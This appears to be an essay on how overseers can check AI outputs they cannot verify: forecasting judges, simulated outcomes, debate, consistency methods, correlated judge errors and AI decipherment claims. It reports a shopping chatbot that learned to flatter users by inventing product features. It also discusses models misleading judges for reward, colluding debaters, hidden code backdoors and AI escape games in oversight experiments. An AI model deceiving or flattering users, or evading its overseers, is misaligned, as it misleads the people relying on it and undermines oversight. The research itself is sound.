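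This seems to bring back the original problem, because a judge that cannot tell good reasoning from bad will reward the wrong things. But the researchers could later compare the forecasts with real outcomes and see that the training had helped. A company could likewise check a judge against outcomes on questions that resolve quickly before relying on it for slower ones. The judge might still fail on the slower questions if they require different skills.

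Training on outcomes can also make forecasts too extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that with enough training a model's forecasts may drift towards 0 or 100 percent, and suggests stopping training earlier, among other remedies. This matters most when the possible loss is large, because an overseer then needs more confidence before acting. If the threshold is 96 percent, a forecast of 98 percent that should have been 85 would lead the overseer to act when they should have waited.

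### Showing the consequences before asking for a rating

When real outcomes would take too long or do harm, developers can simulate them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. Evaluators usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, but in this method they first see a simulated result, such as whether the television the shopper bought has the required resolution. AI models played the shoppers and evaluators during training. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 people.

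| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to please people, in some cases by claiming that products had features they lacked. On average, its customers would have done better to buy nothing, which scored zero.

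A simulation may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues reply that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This is a good answer to the problem of flattery, but it does not help when nobody knows the right answer. In the experiment, a table listed every product's features, so the simulation could draw on the right answer. No simulation can show what would be written on a second Phaistos disc, because the simulation's builders would have to know already.

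### Going back to old answers

Overseers can also keep old outputs and check them when better methods arrive. After Linear B was deciphered, scholars could check earlier guesses about its signs. Around 1950 the German scholar Ernst Sittig combined sign frequencies with resemblances to the Cypriot syllabary and considered 14 sign values certain. Chadwick reports that three were right. In a table by John Myres, 11 of 32 signs were right or nearly right. Kober, who had claimed much less, had placed about 20 signs correctly in her grid.

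Unlike famous case histories, such an audit gives an error rate, as long as the auditor includes outputs nobody complained about. Suppose a company kept all of last year's safety analyses, used a new method to check 100 of them at random, and found eight wrong. It could start with odds of about 11 to 1 that a similar new analysis is right. Those odds would be enough for the $50 million decision above, but not for the $500 million one. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could be anywhere from half to nearly twice the 8% found.

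The warning in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* applies here, because an audit next year cannot undo a catastrophe this year. Later audits are therefore a reason to go ahead only if the company can reverse the decision or survive the loss. Otherwise, they only help correct the starting odds for the next decision. The new method must also differ enough from the old one to catch its mistakes, and a newer model trained on much the same data may not be different enough.

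### Paying for arguments now

Evan Hubinger, who favours markets because they reward good ideas early, adapted them to AI in *AI safety via market making*.

His scheme uses two models and a human judge. The first model predicts the probability the judge will assign to an answer after hearing all the arguments. The second looks for an argument that will change the prediction, and is rewarded more the further the prediction moves. For Stawell's hymn, the first model might start at 60 percent and drop to 20 after the second produces the argument that her spelling rules allow many Greek words. This continues until no argument changes the prediction. The developers then discard the second model and use the first to answer yes-or-no questions.

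The second model might learn to plan ahead, moving the number up with a misleading argument and then earning a second reward by exposing it. Hubinger proposes training the model to pursue only the reward for the next change, so that it presents everything it has at once, and verifying that it ignores later rewards. This may be difficult to verify because it requires determining the model's objective.

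More basically, the number predicts the judge's opinion, which may be wrong. A market in 1660 would have put a high price on the symbolic theory of hieroglyphs. The few who disagreed would have had little reason to bet on a discovery in the distant future. Champollion's letter and the discovery of the Canopus Decree were 44 years apart, and at 5 percent interest, a dollar due in 44 years is worth about 12 cents today.

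To keep the models in such a market honest, a company could promise to test one in 20 of its agents' findings, chosen at random after the arguments have ended, and to base the rewards for those findings on the results. Because the models would not know which findings would be chosen, they would have reason to treat every testable one as if the truth mattered. But if they could tell that a finding was untestable, they would still have reason only to predict what the judge would believe.

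## Experiments on judging AI answers without an answer key

To measure how well people judge answers they cannot check, researchers can choose questions with known answers, withhold the answer key from the judges, and mark their verdicts afterwards. The Royal Asiatic Society could not have marked its judges' verdicts this way in 1857, because no trusted translation of the prism existed.

These experiments cannot include claims nobody can check, since somebody has to know the answers. A method that fails on questions with known answers is unlikely to be safe on harder ones, but success is weaker evidence that a method is safe, because the harder questions may differ in ways that matter.

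### Putting translated segments in order

People who want to translate whale calls are in much the same position as the judges in Christiano's Klingon problem, who can only pick the English that reads better. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposed a test that needs only the English but checks for more than fluency.

A translator translates each segment of a conversation or text without seeing the others. A judge then sees the translated segments in their original order and in a shuffled order, and picks the version that reads more naturally. The translator's score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original order, so a judge who guessed at random would give it a score of about 0.5.

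In an invented example, a young whale asks its mother to dive soon. She says they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the calf replies that it was fifty. The conversation stops making sense if these lines are shuffled. But if cows mostly repeat "I'm here. Where are you?", their calls would make as much sense in any order, so even a perfect cow translator might score 0.5. A low score therefore doesn't show that a translation is wrong.

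To see how well the test works, Paradise and colleagues needed languages with known translations. They took ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias, in languages such as Santali, spoken in India. Fifteen AI models translated the first six paragraphs of each article, one paragraph at a time. The judge was GPT-5, which had picked the original order of ordinary English articles 96 percent of the time. It compared each translation with ten shuffled versions, then repeated each comparison with the positions swapped, in case it favoured whichever version came first. GPT-4 separately scored the translations against the English version of the same article.

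Over all 1,500 translations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no relationship. The correlation rose to 0.96 when Paradise and colleagues averaged the scores by translator, and to 0.86 when they averaged them by language. They repeated the experiment with ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for alien species, and the correlations were 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language.

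The test is therefore much better at ranking translators than at judging a single translation. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation between translations. Some of the rest is noise, because Wikipedia articles in two languages are rarely exact translations of each other. The translators also had help that nobody has with whale communication, since they had probably seen some Santali in training and received long descriptions of the invented languages' grammar and vocabulary.

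A translator that sees the whole text could pass by inventing a coherent story. When GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini translated whole articles, a judge that saw only the English gave more than 94 percent of the translations at least 90 points out of 100, but many of GPT-4o-mini's translations scored zero against the reference. GPT-3.5 turned a Santali article about a railway line in Patna into an essay on wild animals and the courage of forest children. The essay's paragraphs follow one another well enough that shuffling them would probably make it worse.

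Translating each segment separately makes it harder for a translator to continue an invented story from one segment to the next, because it cannot see what it made up earlier. The evaluator has to enforce the separation, for example by starting a new session for every segment.

Even then, a translator could score well while understanding very little. Paradise and colleagues mention segments that begin with rising numbers, where translating only the numbers would earn a perfect score. Encyclopedia articles provide a less obvious clue, since the opening paragraph usually says what the subject is. Suppose a translator recognised opening paragraphs and invented everything else. With six paragraphs, about 83 percent of shuffles move the opening one, and the judge could reject all of those shuffles. Guessing on the rest would bring the score to about 0.92. Evaluators could check for this by leaving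 out the opening paragraph and seeing whether the score falls sharply.

Consistent mistakes are harder to catch. If a translator wrote "aunt" for "mother" throughout the whales' conversation, the reply would still fit the question. The shuffle test can show that a translation preserves some of the original's structure, but the translated words may still have the wrong meanings.

### Answers that fit together

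Another approach is to look for consistency among the answers to many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave a model a set of claims, such as proposed solutions to maths problems, and searched for the set of true and false labels that fitted together best. They scored each set of labels with

U = αP − I

Here P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Two different answers to the same problem cannot both be right, so labelling both "true" counts as a contradiction. Without this penalty, the model could get a high score by labelling everything "true". The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or revises one at a time and mostly keeps the changes that raise the score.

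The researchers then trained models on the labels they had found. On maths problems and on questions about common misconceptions, these models did about as well as models trained on the correct labels. A harder test was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time, and the model was right 80 percent of the time without being given any correct answers.

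This can work because a model has already learned concepts such as mathematical correctness from its training text, and labels that follow one concept are easy to predict from one another. But the formula doesn't require that concept to be truth. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method predicted this person's preferences no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun.

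*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods help, treating several of them, including debate, as ways of finding the set of answers to which a pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. If so, these methods could preserve a mistake that runs through the training text, because the answers that share it would fit together well. For example, a model trained on seventeenth-century books would probably have rated Kircher's view of hieroglyphs as more coherent than Champollion's.

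Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) thought the usual test questions made these methods look better than they are. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they built harder sets of questions and tried a range of methods on them, including one that resembles Wen and colleagues' method but takes less compute.

In one set, each maths problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made it harder for the methods to identify the right solution. In another, the task was to label public statements by politicians and others as accurate or inaccurate, but most methods consistently sorted them by political leaning instead.

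Canavan and colleagues also trained some methods on computer commands that were nearly all safe. In another challenge, they mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. No method did reliably well on these challenges. Combining several methods, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only partly.

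The company in the earlier examples would face several of these difficulties at once. Nearly all its records of a model's behaviour would be harmless, and some would be impossible to classify. If its agents sorted the records by consistency alone, they might separate conversations with angry users from those with polite ones. The staff could easily mistake this neat division for the one they wanted.

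### Models that make the same mistakes

A majority vote among several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the results of such a vote among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer but the vote did not select it.

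When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges who would provide the same information is

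n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges would count as nine independent judges if their errors were unrelated (φ = 0), but as only one if they always went wrong together (φ = 1). Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 questions. They were right on 290 of these, or 91 percent, and wrong on 29. Independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake, and Kohli calculates that their unanimous verdicts would be right 99.99 percent of the time. An overseer who relied on that figure would expect one unanimous answer in 10,000 to be wrong, when the actual rate in this experiment was one in 11.

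Some of the errors may be reasonable opinions, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which the 100 people disagreed. But differences in how much people disagreed explained at most about a third of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

The panel did not do noticeably better than its best member on any of the three sets of questions. It got 72.0 percent right on the set above, where the best model got 71.8, and it trailed the best model by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. A panel can still be useful, because finding the best model takes an answer key. The nine models averaged about 67.5 percent on the set above, so an overseer who had to pick one blindly would have done better with the panel.

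Choosing more capable judges may not make them more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among models that are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Their main panel of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, so it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, one AI system seemed significantly better than another only when the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

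Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how language models and another kind of automated judge score work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Shared training may explain this. The human markers may also have followed unwritten conventions, in which case some of the shared errors came from the criteria rather than the judges.

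Some methods try to get more from a group of models than a vote. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes scoring a model by how much its answer helps a weaker but honest model predict what other models will answer. This rewards informative answers, not just popular ones, and is meant to resist deception. But if all the models had learned the same false fact, one model's answer might help predict the others' answers very well.

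### Marking the judge before using it

An overseer can test an AI judge on deliberately planted errors. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, did this before choosing a judge for translated film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. The judge saw the original and the translation and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the translation used a polite form of Korean. "Yes" always meant the translation met the requirement.

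Haznitrama and Oh altered some translations to break one requirement and checked whether the judge noticed. They also reversed the questions, so that the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no" while the content stayed the same.

| Judge | Planted errors caught | Fall in accuracy when questions were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 6.1 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 23.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 58.0 points |

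DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 38.6 percent, which is worse than chance. It had apparently got many of the original questions right by leaning towards "yes". The planted errors alone would not have revealed this, because DeepSeek caught as many of them as Gemini did. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning would not have revealed it either, because all three judges changed at most about 3 percent of their verdicts.

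Haznitrama and Oh chose Gemini and compared it with human annotators. Gemini and the annotators agreed on 75.4 percent of the questions, but the published figure for agreement beyond chance implies that they would have agreed on about 59 percent by chance alone. The annotators read only the target language and did not see the original, so they could not always tell who was right. The researchers could not find people fluent in both languages for all 12 directions of translation.

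The judges did best on literal meaning, worse on tone and purpose, and worst on cultural and social expectations. A judge that notices a wrong number may miss an insult, so an overseer should plant errors of every kind that matters.

### Debate and the gap in ability

A judge may do better with help from AI models. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models debate, hoping that recognising a flaw takes less ability than finding it. If so, a weaker judge could follow an argument they could not have made. Critique relies on the same idea but involves no debate. A model points out flaws in an answer, and the judge assesses them.

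Experiments in 2023 and 2024 suggested that judges could become more accurate by interacting with stronger models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how the result depends on the gap in ability between the two. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one model acts as overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. A gap of 400 points means people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

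From the results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing the arguments | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one player in six who is hiding their role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
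| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a story told by a third model | 9.4% |

The estimates are even lower for larger gaps. Debate looks best, but part of its lead comes from its format, because a judge guessing at random would choose the right side of a single debate half the time.

The trend in the results is more encouraging than the success rate. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges were right more often, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But more capable judges may simply know more of the answers, so this result alone does not show that the arguments helped. On BoolQ, another set of questions, more capable judges and debaters did little better than less capable ones.

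In Backdoor Code, ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. More capable opponents more often managed to write a flaw that worked, while the overseer's chance of noticing a working flaw stayed about the same.

The percentages in the table are predictions for a chain of overseers. People would trust a weak model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Under the formula Engels and colleagues use, an overseer in an evenly balanced game has a 9 percent chance against an opponent 400 points stronger. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points gives a 24 percent chance at each step and 6 percent overall.

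The result is different in a game that favours the overseer. If the overseer has a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time, and two steps succeed about 58 percent of the time. How promising a chain of overseers is therefore depends on the game each of them has to play. The researchers tested only single steps, and in a real chain a mistake at one step could make a mistake at the next more likely.

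The models were also told to oppose each other. Two debaters that cooperated might agree on a false answer, and the judge would hear no objection. One side may also be easier to argue, whether or not it is true.

### Training on approval

A judge's errors do more harm when developers train a model on the verdicts. Canavan and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, first released in 2024, in which training on human feedback made models more convincing to people but not more accurate.

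Suppose, for example, that a model is right half the time, and a human judge approves all its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. The judge approves 65 percent of the answers overall, and 77 percent of the approved answers are right. Now suppose training makes the model more persuasive, so that the judge approves 60 percent of its wrong answers. Approval rises to 80 percent, which looks like progress, but the model is still right only half the time, and the share of approved answers that are right falls from 77 to 63 percent.

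The shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings, described earlier, had a similar effect: it satisfied customers only until they discovered what they had bought.

Wen and colleagues tried to avoid relying on human approval. They used their consistency method to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a model to predict those labels, and used its scores to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average the assistant did about as well as one trained with human labels, though it was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and coding. These ratings came from another AI model's scoring system, so they cannot show whether the assistant was any less likely to mislead people. An assistant trained this way could still learn to exploit mistakes in the labels, though these might differ from the mistakes a person would make.

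### Words attached to the wrong meaning

According to a popular but untrue story, Captain Cook's expedition asked an Australian the name of an animal and wrote down "kangaroo", which meant something else. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) use "kangaroo" for any word that a translator has unknowingly given the wrong meaning. The mistake can last a long time because the wrong meaning may fit every example anyone has seen.

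The experiment used a world small enough that every mistake could be caught. It had 32 scenes, each with one to four triangles or circles that were red or blue and fast or still. An invented language had six words for describing the scenes. *Zumu* meant red and fast, *tin* meant that the number of shapes was odd, and there was no word for shape. A computer program had to work out what the words meant by showing scenes to a speaker and seeing which words came back. The speaker was either a second program or GPT-4o-mini, which was told to follow the dictionary.

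The program begins with 32 possible meanings for each word and eliminates those that do not fit the replies. It then shows pairs of scenes that differ in one respect, to see whether the word changes. Before accepting a meaning, it predicts whether the speaker will use the word for a new scene and records the prediction before asking. If it gives up on a word, it can try again in a second round under stricter rules.

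The choice of scene makes a large difference. If the program thinks *zumu* might mean "red and fast" or "red and triangular", a fast red triangle is useless, because both meanings predict the word. A fast red circle separates them. Cordella and Cappelli compared choosing scenes at random with choosing those on which the remaining meanings disagreed most, over 50 runs each:

| Method | Correct words, out of 6 | Wrong words | Unresolved words |
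|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenes, one round | 4.18 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| Chosen scenes, one round | 4.06 | 0 | 1.94 |
| Chosen scenes, two rounds | 4.72 | 0 | 1.28 |

Choosing the scenes removed the errors but left more words unresolved, and the second round more than offset that increase. With random scenes, the second round helped less and introduced a new error. The new error was accepting "red and triangular" as the translation of *zumu* after a successful prediction about a fast red triangle.

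Cordella and Cappelli then limited the examples to the 24 scenes on which the two meanings of *zumu* agree. A program that only looked for patterns in these examples chose the wrong meaning in all 50 runs, although its statistics were sound. The full method, which could still construct other scenes, eliminated the wrong meaning in every run, after about 41 exchanges on average. It then accepted the right meaning in 28 runs and left the word unresolved in 22.

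When the researchers removed the other eight scenes from the world entirely, no method could distinguish the two meanings. The full method reported both as possible in 9 runs and gave no answer in 41. This is more useful than a guess because it shows an overseer what evidence is missing.

Mistakes by the speaker weaken the method. When each word had a 2 percent chance of wrongly appearing or disappearing, the program still accepted no wrong meanings, but it got only 3.54 words right per run. At 10 percent, it got 1.16 right and 0.10 wrong. Cordella and Cappelli emphasise that it mostly gave no answer, but about 8 percent of the meanings it accepted were wrong, a higher share than with random scenes and a perfect speaker.

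The world is also tiny, and the program's initial list included the right meaning for all but two words. One of them, *nur*, means that the scene has more objects than the one before. Language models then suggested extra meanings for the program to test. It found the right meaning for 18 percent of these hard words with suggestions from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 72 percent with suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it accepted no wrong meanings.

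This arrangement could suit AI research, where models can produce many hypotheses and people may be able to test the predictions. Suppose a company's agents say they have found the activity inside a model that corresponds to lying. In every example so far, the model may also have been saying something unpopular, so the activity could correspond to that instead. Staff could test the claim by writing conversations in which the model lies to say something popular, and others in which it tells an unpopular truth. They would need to know which conversations contain a lie, but not how the agents found the activity.

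A model can answer new questions, unlike the maker of the Phaistos disc, who can no longer be shown a new scene. However, Cordella and Cappelli did not test a speaker that deliberately lies. If such a speaker recognised the decisive questions, it could answer those falsely and the rest honestly.

### Which errors each check catches

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
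| Shuffling translated segments | Content made up separately for each segment | A wrong meaning used consistently |
| Consistency among answers | Contradictions and scattered mistakes | Answers that consistently follow something other than truth |
| Agreement among models | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most of the models share |
| Planted errors and reversed questions | A judge that overlooks known kinds of error or leans towards "yes" | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
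| Debate | Flaws that an opponent finds and the judge can follow | Flaws that neither side mentions or the judge cannot follow |
| Questions on which meanings disagree | A wrong meaning that fits all earlier examples | Differences that no available question reveals |

Kircher might have passed several of these checks, because his method was consistent. Both sides in a debate in 1650 would probably have believed that hieroglyphs were sacred symbols. The useful question would have been one with different answers under that belief and its rival, such as whether the signs on an emperor's monument spell his name.

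Adding a check helps most when it catches errors that the other checks miss. If five models agree and their answers are also consistent, the two results may not be independent evidence, since a false belief learned from the same training text could produce both. A well-chosen new case can contradict that belief if someone can find out what happens in it.

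## AI outputs in use that their readers cannot check

Outside these experiments, people who use AI seldom have correct answers to compare its outputs with. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month in nearly 250 languages, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news article (Colliander, 2026). A full-time reviewer who checked 5,000 words an hour would check about 800,000 a month, so checking everything would take 1.25 million reviewers. Most of the output must therefore go unchecked, even in languages that millions of people could check. Experts also warn that errors become harder to find as AI text sounds more natural (Colliander, 2026).

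### Machine translation in small languages

Greenlandic is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. In September 2025 Wikimedia's language committee accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic Wikipedia. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Some of the text came from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and, more recently, tools such as Google Translate. This machine-translated text was often nonsense, and the committee feared it would misrepresent the language.

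False articles stayed on Scots Wikipedia for about seven years before the public found out. The Greenlandic site did have someone looking for errors, its only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language and kept deleting the nonsense. But hardly anyone was writing real articles to replace it. The committee did not count the false articles or date the first one, so this case doesn't show how long detection took.

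Developers of translation programs also had trouble measuring how bad the output was. *A New Benchmark for Kalaallisut-Danish Neural Machine Translation* (Kristensen-McLachlan and Nedergård, 2024) notes that Greenlandic had historically lacked standard test sets and robust evaluation. Without them, a company can add a language to its product and not know whether the translations are usable.

People notice translation errors sooner when many readers know both languages. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reports that GCTranslate, the Canadian government's AI translator, made many errors in its first six months. Canada's official languages are English and French, so the government employs many people who can compare the two versions.

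A comparison of this kind also exposed errors in AI translations of existing Wikipedia articles, including claims the AI had made up. Editors restricted several contributors who were being paid to produce the translations. *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia* (Holwerda, 2026) quotes this from the news site 404 Media. Holwerda, who worked as a professional translator for more than 15 years, blames a belief among programmers that translation is a matter of finding and replacing words, roughly the method the teenager on Scots Wikipedia used.

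Deleting a false article does not remove the copies that developers have already collected as training data. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of language models for Yiddish, examined the Yiddish part of mC4, a large collection of web pages used to train multilingual models. The researchers looked for web addresses suggesting that a page was one of many automatic translations of the same site, ran a second program to identify each document's language, and inspected hundreds of sites by hand. At least 29.8 percent of the documents appeared to be machine translations, and another 21.9 percent were Hebrew that software had mislabeled as Yiddish.

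A model trained on this collection would therefore learn some of its Yiddish from earlier programs' mistakes. If people then published its translations online, the next collection could include those too. The count is evidence for only the first half of this loop. The damage would depend on how bad the translations were, but languages with little other text to outweigh the errors are most at risk.

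Machine translation can also distort the tests that developers use to measure progress. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes how researchers further trained a model in Greek, then tested it on school maths problems. They translated most of the problems with a commercial AI model from the same family as the one that had produced their training material. As a check, they kept 250 problems that people had translated.

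The original model got 95.6 percent of the human-translated problems right but only 90.7 percent of the machine-translated ones. Compared with the original, two retrained versions did slightly worse on the human translations but more than four points better on the machine translations, probably because they had learned the commercial model's style of Greek. Searching the training data for copies of the test questions would not have revealed this, because the questions were new and only the style was familiar. A developer without the 250 human translations would have concluded that the training had improved the model's maths.

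### AI readings of undeciphered scripts

AI has also made it easier for non-specialists to work on old codes and scripts. *'Mixed feelings' as AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a coded message Napoleon ordered more than 200 years ago was solved in only hours. The hidden text was presumably French, so a solution that makes sense needs little further confirmation if the message is well over the unicity distance, the length beyond which only one sensible solution is expected.

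Linear A, the Cretan script that preceded Linear B, is a much harder case because nobody knows its language. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, announced that he had deciphered it as an extinct Semitic ancestor of biblical Hebrew. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), a blog post by someone who knows him socially, describes how he used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write programs that search and compare the digitised inscriptions. He proposed sounds for 40 signs, 13 of which had no known value, and English meanings for 408 words. When the post appeared, specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing his claims.

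The main discovery concerned the first word of a prayer that occurs, with variations, at five sanctuaries. Scholars can sound out most Linear A signs by borrowing values from Linear B, but this word contains sign 301, which Linear B lacks. Di Mino read it as *na*. With the next two signs, *wa* and *ja*, this gave him *nawaya*, which he connected with a Semitic root meaning "to dwell".

Semitic roots usually have three consonants, and here the last two, *w* and *y*, were already fixed. Di Mino needed a first consonant that made a suitable word, and *n* was not the only candidate. Hebrew has roots of the same shape that mean "hope", "command" and "desire", any of which might appear in a prayer. The same prayer uses the ordinary sign for *na* in several other words, so on his reading the scribes wrote one syllable in two ways in a single text. This is possible, since some scripts have two signs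 for the same sound, but it needs an explanation. Di Mino may have other reasons for choosing *na*, but producing a suitable verb is weak evidence for it.

His programs let him test many more ideas than would have been practical by hand, which is useful but also makes accidental matches more likely. If one wrong idea in a thousand fits the inscriptions by accident, someone who tries 5,000 wrong ideas should expect about five false discoveries. Readers would need to know how many ideas he tried and how he chose among them. Di Mino also says his work solves problems in translating Linear B. That could become a good test, because specialists can read Linear B, but they would have to agree on what the problems were before seeing his solutions.

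On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, a data scientist, announced a reading of the Indus script, also made with Claude. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Raj and his collaborators asked Claude to decipher the script and got the answer that this was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone. Raj replied that people had deciphered Linear B without one, and asked how. The resulting paper gives meanings for 150 signs, which account for 86 percent of all legible signs, and Raj says it lets him read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions.

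The paper assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many of the seals carry names and titles. The AI guessed what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated that word into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then judged that Old Tamil personal names fitted the seals best. As a control, the team scrambled the signs on the seals and ran the comparison again. They reasoned that if the scrambled seals could not be read, the pattern in the real ones was genuine.

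Scrambling the signs is a sensible check, but it mainly tests whether their order matters. If Indus carvers always put certain signs first and others last, a method that looks for this pattern will do better on real seals than on scrambled ones, whatever language the carvers spoke. Choosing the best of three languages does not show that it is the correct one either, because one has to rank first even if all three are wrong.

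Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, found a better test. He ran Japanese through Raj's code and could "read" the same seal in that language too. Nobody thinks people in the Indus Valley wrote Japanese 4,000 years ago, so the method can produce false readings. A plausible Tamil name on a seal is therefore little evidence for the reading, though showing that Japanese fits all the seals as well as Tamil does would take a comparison over the whole collection. Names are a poor test of any decipherment because they need not make sense together and so, in Shannon's terms, have little redundancy.

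Garlapati's objection appeared in *National Geographic* ten days after Raj's announcement, whereas Manly took ten years to publish his full case against Newbold. Both critics relied on showing that the method they were criticizing could produce almost anything. Garlapati could show this quickly because he had Raj's code to run, which also meant he did not have to argue about whether he had applied the method properly.

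Sinha and Ashraf (2025) write that hundreds of attempts to decipher the Indus script have failed, which is a reason to give any new attempt low odds at first. *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script* (yajnadevam, 2024) cites Shannon, treats the inscriptions as one large cipher, and reads them as grammatical Sanskrit. It was not presented as an AI decipherment. At least one of the Sanskrit and Tamil readings must be wrong.

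Computers have long been involved in such claims. In the late 1960s, a Soviet team led by Knorozov, the Maya decipherer, and a Finnish team led by Asko Parpola independently announced that computer analysis had shown the language of the Indus script to be an early form of Dravidian, the family that includes Tamil. Parpola now claims much less. In a 2025 message to a scholarly mailing list, *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, he said he had proposed at least partly verifiable interpretations of some two dozen signs, and thought a complete decipherment impossible with the material now available.

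No held-out text has yet confirmed either AI reading. Di Mino or Raj could arrange a partial test by fixing every value and rule, then having someone else apply them to inscriptions that neither they nor their AI had used. For the Indus script, that person should also apply a rival set of rules, such as Garlapati's Japanese ones, and compare the results.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians got much faster answers in the autumn of 2026. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, so a computer could check it. OpenAI published the proof and its Lean version on 26 October, as described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026).

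On the same day, it released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The result is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

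In a formal check, a computer checks whether the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms. This works equally well whether the prover is honest, careless or trying to deceive. The person relying on the result must trust the checking program, but its core is small and many people have examined it. Fluent writing does not affect the check, whereas the polish of the Runamo poem made a bad first step look better.

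The check does not cover whether the formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A mathematician who forgot this could write a statement that differed from the intended theorem, and a flawless proof of it would prove the wrong thing. Definitions matter even more for Yang–Mills theory. Before anyone can prove that a quantum theory exists, people who know the physics must decide what properties something needs to count as that theory.

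This still leaves the overseer with much less to check. A proof may be thousands of lines long, while the statement and its definitions may take up a few pages. Experts can read those pages closely and let the computer check the proof.

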